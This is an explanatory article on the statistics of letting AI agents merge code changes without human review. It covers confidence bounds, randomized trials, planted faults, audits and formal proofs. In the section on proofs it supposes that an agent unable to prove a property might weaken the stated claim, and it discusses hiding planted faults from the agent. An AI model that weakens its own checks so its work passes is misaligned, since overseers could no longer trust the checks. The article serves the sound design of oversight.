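As before, the chance that n independent changes all succeed is (1 − p)^n, where p is each one's chance of failing. A long clean record would be very unlikely if p were high, so the record limits how high p can plausibly be. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

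p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use it for samples of more than 30.

For Vercel's 671 changes, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.45%, or one failure in about 224 changes. Vercel reports 0.6% because it used the Wilson method. After n changes with no failures, the Wilson upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 3.84/674.84, or 0.57%. Most of the gap arises because the rule's bound has 95% confidence and the Wilson limit has 97.5%. A 95% interval normally leaves out 2.5% at each end, but after no failures the lower end is zero, so only the 2.5% above the upper limit is left out, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Both figures are below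 the 1% limit Vercel had set.

Shorter records support weaker claims. Intercom's pilot of just over 100 changes gives a bound of about 3%. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports 500 AI-approved pull requests at the messaging company Customer.io without a production incident, which gives a bound of 0.6%.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. Vercel merges about 230 changes a week without review in that codebase, so a rate of 0.45% would mean about one bad change a week. The company can tolerate that if the changes only affect page styling. The same bound is too high for a team that makes 50 changes a week to its ledger's posting code. At that rate, the team would merge a faulty change every four or five weeks, and a single misplaced payment identifier can create half a million dollars of false income.

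The table shows how long a company would need to support lower bounds, assuming that nothing fails in the meantime.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean changes needed | Time at 1,300 a week | Time at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 weeks | 1.4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 23 weeks | 14 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.4 years | 144 years |

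Meta could reach 300,000 merged changes in a few weeks only by counting many different kinds of change together. A clean record made up mostly of deletions of unused code is weak evidence about the few harder changes.

Changes from the same model and instructions also tend to fail together, which weakens the evidence further. In the extreme case where 700 changes come in seven batches of 100 and each batch is either all right or all wrong, the company has observed only seven trials. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, but solving the equation exactly gives an upper bound of 35%.

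An upper bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds in later calculations to be conservative may lead to worse decisions. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for someone who starts with no idea of the rate. After n successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2), which is 0.15% for Vercel. On the same assumptions, there are even odds that at least one of the next 672 changes will fail.

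Bounds become even more misleading when people add them up, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If ten codebases each have 300 clean changes, the bound for each is 1%. But together they have 3,000 clean changes, so the bound on their average rate is 0.1%. A manager who planned for 1% in every codebase would be assuming that all ten were at their upper bounds at once.

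### Why testing can't reach very low rates

Aviation engineers faced this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

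Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the amount of testing nearly twelvefold less than quadrupled the average time between failures. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to watch the repaired program run for a long time before they can trust it as much as they did before the failure. The same is true of an agent after a team corrects its instructions.

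A company might hope to reach a very low error rate by combining checks, but that works only if the checks' errors are independent, which Butler and Finelli show is hard to establish. In their example, separately written versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the engineers would believe the system was about a thousand times safer than it was.

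Testing is much more practical for a program that runs rarely but quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same one-in-a-billion standard would take about 16 days. Some month-end ledger code is like this. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that once computers can run enough tests, the main doubt is whether the test can recognise a wrong answer. A test that checks only that debits equal credits will miss a wrong sales tax, however many refunds it runs. Testing also covers only one version of the program, and doesn't show how often the agent's next change will be wrong.

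### Making a fair comparison

Because a clean record proves so little by itself, companies often compare it with the record of changes that people reviewed. At Vercel, engineers reverted none of the 671 unreviewed low-risk changes and two of the 513 reviewed ones. If review made no difference, the chance that both reverts would fall in the reviewed group is

(513/1,184) × (512/1,183) ≈ 0.19

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.2, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The result therefore doesn't show that skipping review is safer. It doesn't show that skipping review is harmless either, because a trial this small could easily miss a real increase. Vercel also didn't assign the groups at random.

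Adams and colleagues have far more data on Meta's RADAR, and their p-values are so small that chance can't explain its low revert and incident rates. But the researchers can't rule out selection, meaning that the rates may be low because the changes were low-risk to begin with. Suppose ordinary changes cause 100 incidents per 100,000, and low-risk ones cause one when people review them. If skipping review doubled the low-risk rate to two, it would still be one fiftieth of the ordinary rate. Meta's ratio is also one fiftieth, so it could look this good even if removing the reviewers had doubled the number of incidents.

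A fair trial needs random assignment within one tier. The company sorts changes as usual, and a computer then randomly assigns each change in the tier to either required or optional human review. Apart from the review, the two groups should differ only by chance. Some engineers will ask for a review anyway, as many of Vercel's did. Analysts should still count those changes in their assigned group, because moving them would bring back the selection bias that randomization removes.

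When an agent produces a batch of similar changes, the computer should assign the whole batch either to be reviewed or to skip review. If it splits the batch, a reviewer who spots an error in one change may also stop the unreviewed ones, which makes the unreviewed group look safer than it is.

Such a trial needs about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. At 300 low-risk changes a week, that takes 40 weeks. A smaller company can learn more from what reviewers find than from reverts. Vercel's reviewers asked for changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, while engineers reverted only 0.2%. Some of those requests may have been about style, so a smaller company should have someone sort its own reviewers' requests and count only the real faults.

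Reviews also spread knowledge of the code among engineers. Adams and colleagues judge that Meta loses little of this now, because the changes RADAR handles are so different from the ones people usually review, but they expect this could change as RADAR covers more.

### Counting errors that nobody notices

A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. Zero reverts in 671 changes therefore puts a limit only on how many faults were noticed. If people notice one fault in ten during the trial, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.5%. This hardly matters for styling changes, where most faults are visible, but for ledgers and backups most of the risk is in faults that nobody has noticed yet, so a company needs to look for them deliberately.

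For a ledger, a team can count reconciliation differences and trace each one to the change that caused it, recording the amount and how long the error went unnoticed. If errors start going unnoticed for longer, that is a warning even if the number of differences stays the same. For backups, the team can count failed restore tests.

Planting faults produces evidence much faster than waiting for real ones. An engineer prepares, say, 60 changes with known faults, submits them among ordinary ones and makes sure none can reach production. If the checks catch all 60, the rule of three puts the share they miss below 5%. If the agent proposes a harmful change once in 200, fewer than one merged change in 4,000 should then be harmful. Confirming the same rate without planted faults would take 12,000 merged changes in a row with no harmful one. This method works only if the planted faults resemble the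 agent's real ones, so engineers should base them on past incidents and rejected changes. They should also keep the planted faults hidden from the agent and from whoever tunes the checks.

An audit can find faults that nobody thought to plant. Each week, a computer picks some merged changes at random, and an engineer who had no part in them examines each one closely. If 300 audited changes contain no detected faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, assuming auditors catch every fault. If they catch only half, the bound is 2%. The sample should include changes from several months ago, because some errors appear only after the month-end accounts or a customer's annual renewal.

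A high acceptance rate for an AI reviewer's comments can't replace these measures. Stark writes that Ona considered letting its agent approve changes partly because engineers had accepted 88% of its comments. That shows the agent seldom wasted their time, but an agent that commented on one obvious bug and missed nine others would score 100%. Ona also spent two weeks identifying pull requests where the human reviewer had added nothing but an approval. This was a better test, though it couldn't reveal faults that both the agent and the reviewer had missed.

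### What a proof adds

A formal proof avoids the problem of sample size because it shows by logic that a program has some property for every input of a given kind, and a computer can check each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an ideal job for language models, because a small, well-verified checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The model's reliability then affects how many attempts it needs but hardly affects whether an accepted proof is correct.

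Until recently, few companies could afford formal verification. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took experts 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the proof code at a billion lines, far more than people could review.

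The proofs cover 239 small test programs that each pass data to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Millions of random tests could not show this, because they might never include an input that causes a crash.

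But Claude did not prove that the libraries give correct answers, or that every other way of calling them is safe. The results apply to single-threaded programs in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor type much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof published a week later that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Both projects worked on compiled code, so a compiler bug can't undermine the results.

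Other proofs cover only a description of the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate part of the company's software in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This led to 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. But if Claude had restated the software wrongly, a result proved about the restatement could still have been false of the software. Tolmach and Klaus's company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, but they make a sound argument that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

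Littlewood and Strigini had identified the same two weaknesses in 1993. They expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs, but thought the gap between the formal description and the real world would remain. They then knew of no real problem small enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance. There are now proofs for many small programs, but in 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. A company that relies on proofs should keep that record.

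For a ledger, an engineer could have an agent prove that the posting code never accepts the same payment identifier twice. The proof would hold for every possible sequence of payments, and the company could rerun it after each change. But if another change gave every retry a new identifier, the ledger would post duplicate payments again even though the proof remained valid. A proof can therefore justify less testing of the property it covers, but not moving the whole ledger to a lower tier. The file that states the property also needs a path rule, because an agent that can't prove a claim might weaken it instead.

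### Rules for promotion and suspension

**Minimum sample.** To get the number of clean changes it needs, a company should divide three by the highest failure rate it can accept. Meta requires a runbook to have no production incidents in 60 days and a minimum number of merged changes. The minimum matters because a runbook can go 60 days without an incident by luck. Suppose a runbook makes ten changes a day and one in 1,000 does harm. It has a 55% chance of making 600 changes in 60 days without an incident, so about 27 of 50 such runbooks would meet the 60-day condition.

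The record should also show how the changes would have done without a reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that 59% of the changes made by RACER, the agent that runs Meta's runbooks, merged without human revisions. Many of the others presumably needed a person to correct them, but they appear as successes in a production record. Meta's limit on human rejections partly corrects for this. A company can go further by counting every change that passed its automatic checks but that a person then had to fix.

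A change should count as clean only after it has been in use long enough for most errors to appear. The team can estimate how long that is from past incidents. If 95% of similar faults came to light within 30 days, a change merged yesterday is too recent to count.

**A fresh trial after a model change.** Ona's rule that a new model needs fresh approval should also cover major changes to the model's instructions or tools, and approval should require a new trial. But AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and a trial can take longer than that. A team can keep using the same model for the tier until a trial of the next one is complete. Or it can rely mainly on fixed checks, which it can test by planting errors, whichever model writes the code. The team can run the new model on old tasks within days, then give it a low daily cap while it builds up a record.

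**Automatic suspension.** The system should suspend automatic merging by itself when failures reach a preset limit. One serious incident or the same error in two changes should be enough. Suspension only sends the changes back to a human reviewer, so a false alarm does little harm. The team can lift the suspension after finding the cause, but a corrected check or prompt needs a new trial.

Some changes should never be eligible. If a company changes its backup retention once a month, collecting 300 clean changes would take 25 years, and by then neither the agent nor the storage system would be the same.

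### One decision, worked through

Consider a company whose agents open 40 pull requests a week that each add an empty column to a busy table. An engineer reviews each pull request, which takes 20 minutes and costs $30. A bad change locks the table for a few minutes and costs about $3,000. Skipping review saves money as long as it causes less than one extra failure per 100 changes, because $30/$3,000 is 1%. The company halves this to leave a margin, so it needs to bound the failure rate at 0.5%, which takes 600 clean changes.

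Most faults appear within minutes, but a monthly report that copies the whole table might fail weeks later. The company therefore counts a change only after 35 days. Collecting 600 changes takes 15 weeks and the last ones must be watched for another five, so the trial takes 20 weeks. During the trial, an engineer still reviews every change before seeing the results of the automatic checks. A change is a failure if it passed the checks and either did harm or would have done harm had the engineer not stopped it.

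In the twelfth week, the engineer finds a failure. The agent has added a column with a default value that the database must calculate separately for each row, so the database would rewrite the whole table while holding a lock. The checks had looked for risky indexes and foreign keys but not for this. The upper bound on the failure rate must now be calculated from the chance of seeing at most one failure, which raises it from about 3/n to 4.74/n, where n is the number of changes. Even if the trial had no more failures, the bound after 600 changes would be 0.79%, which is too high.

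The team adds a rule for such defaults. Because the team wrote the rule knowing which change it had to catch, they discard the earlier count and start again. This time all 600 changes are clean, and the checks stop all 60 planted faults.

The company can now let these changes merge without review. At a failure rate of 0.5%, failures would cost $15 per change, half the cost of a review, so the company would save at least about $31,000 a year. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an expected failure rate of one in 602, at which failures would cost about $5 per change and the company would save about $52,000 a year. Engineers still audit four merged changes a week, chosen at random.

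The company also suspends the tier after any serious incident or after two lesser faults within 13 weeks. If the failure rate is one in 602, the two-fault rule has about a 21% chance of triggering a false alarm in any 13-week period. If a new kind of error raises the rate to 1%, the chance of suspension is about 97%.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for the ledger. Suppose agents propose one change a week to the posting code, review costs $300 because it needs an accountant, and an undetected fault costs $500,000. Skipping review would save money only if it caused less than one extra failure in about 1,700 changes. Supporting a rate that low would take 5,000 changes without a failure, or about 96 years at one a week.
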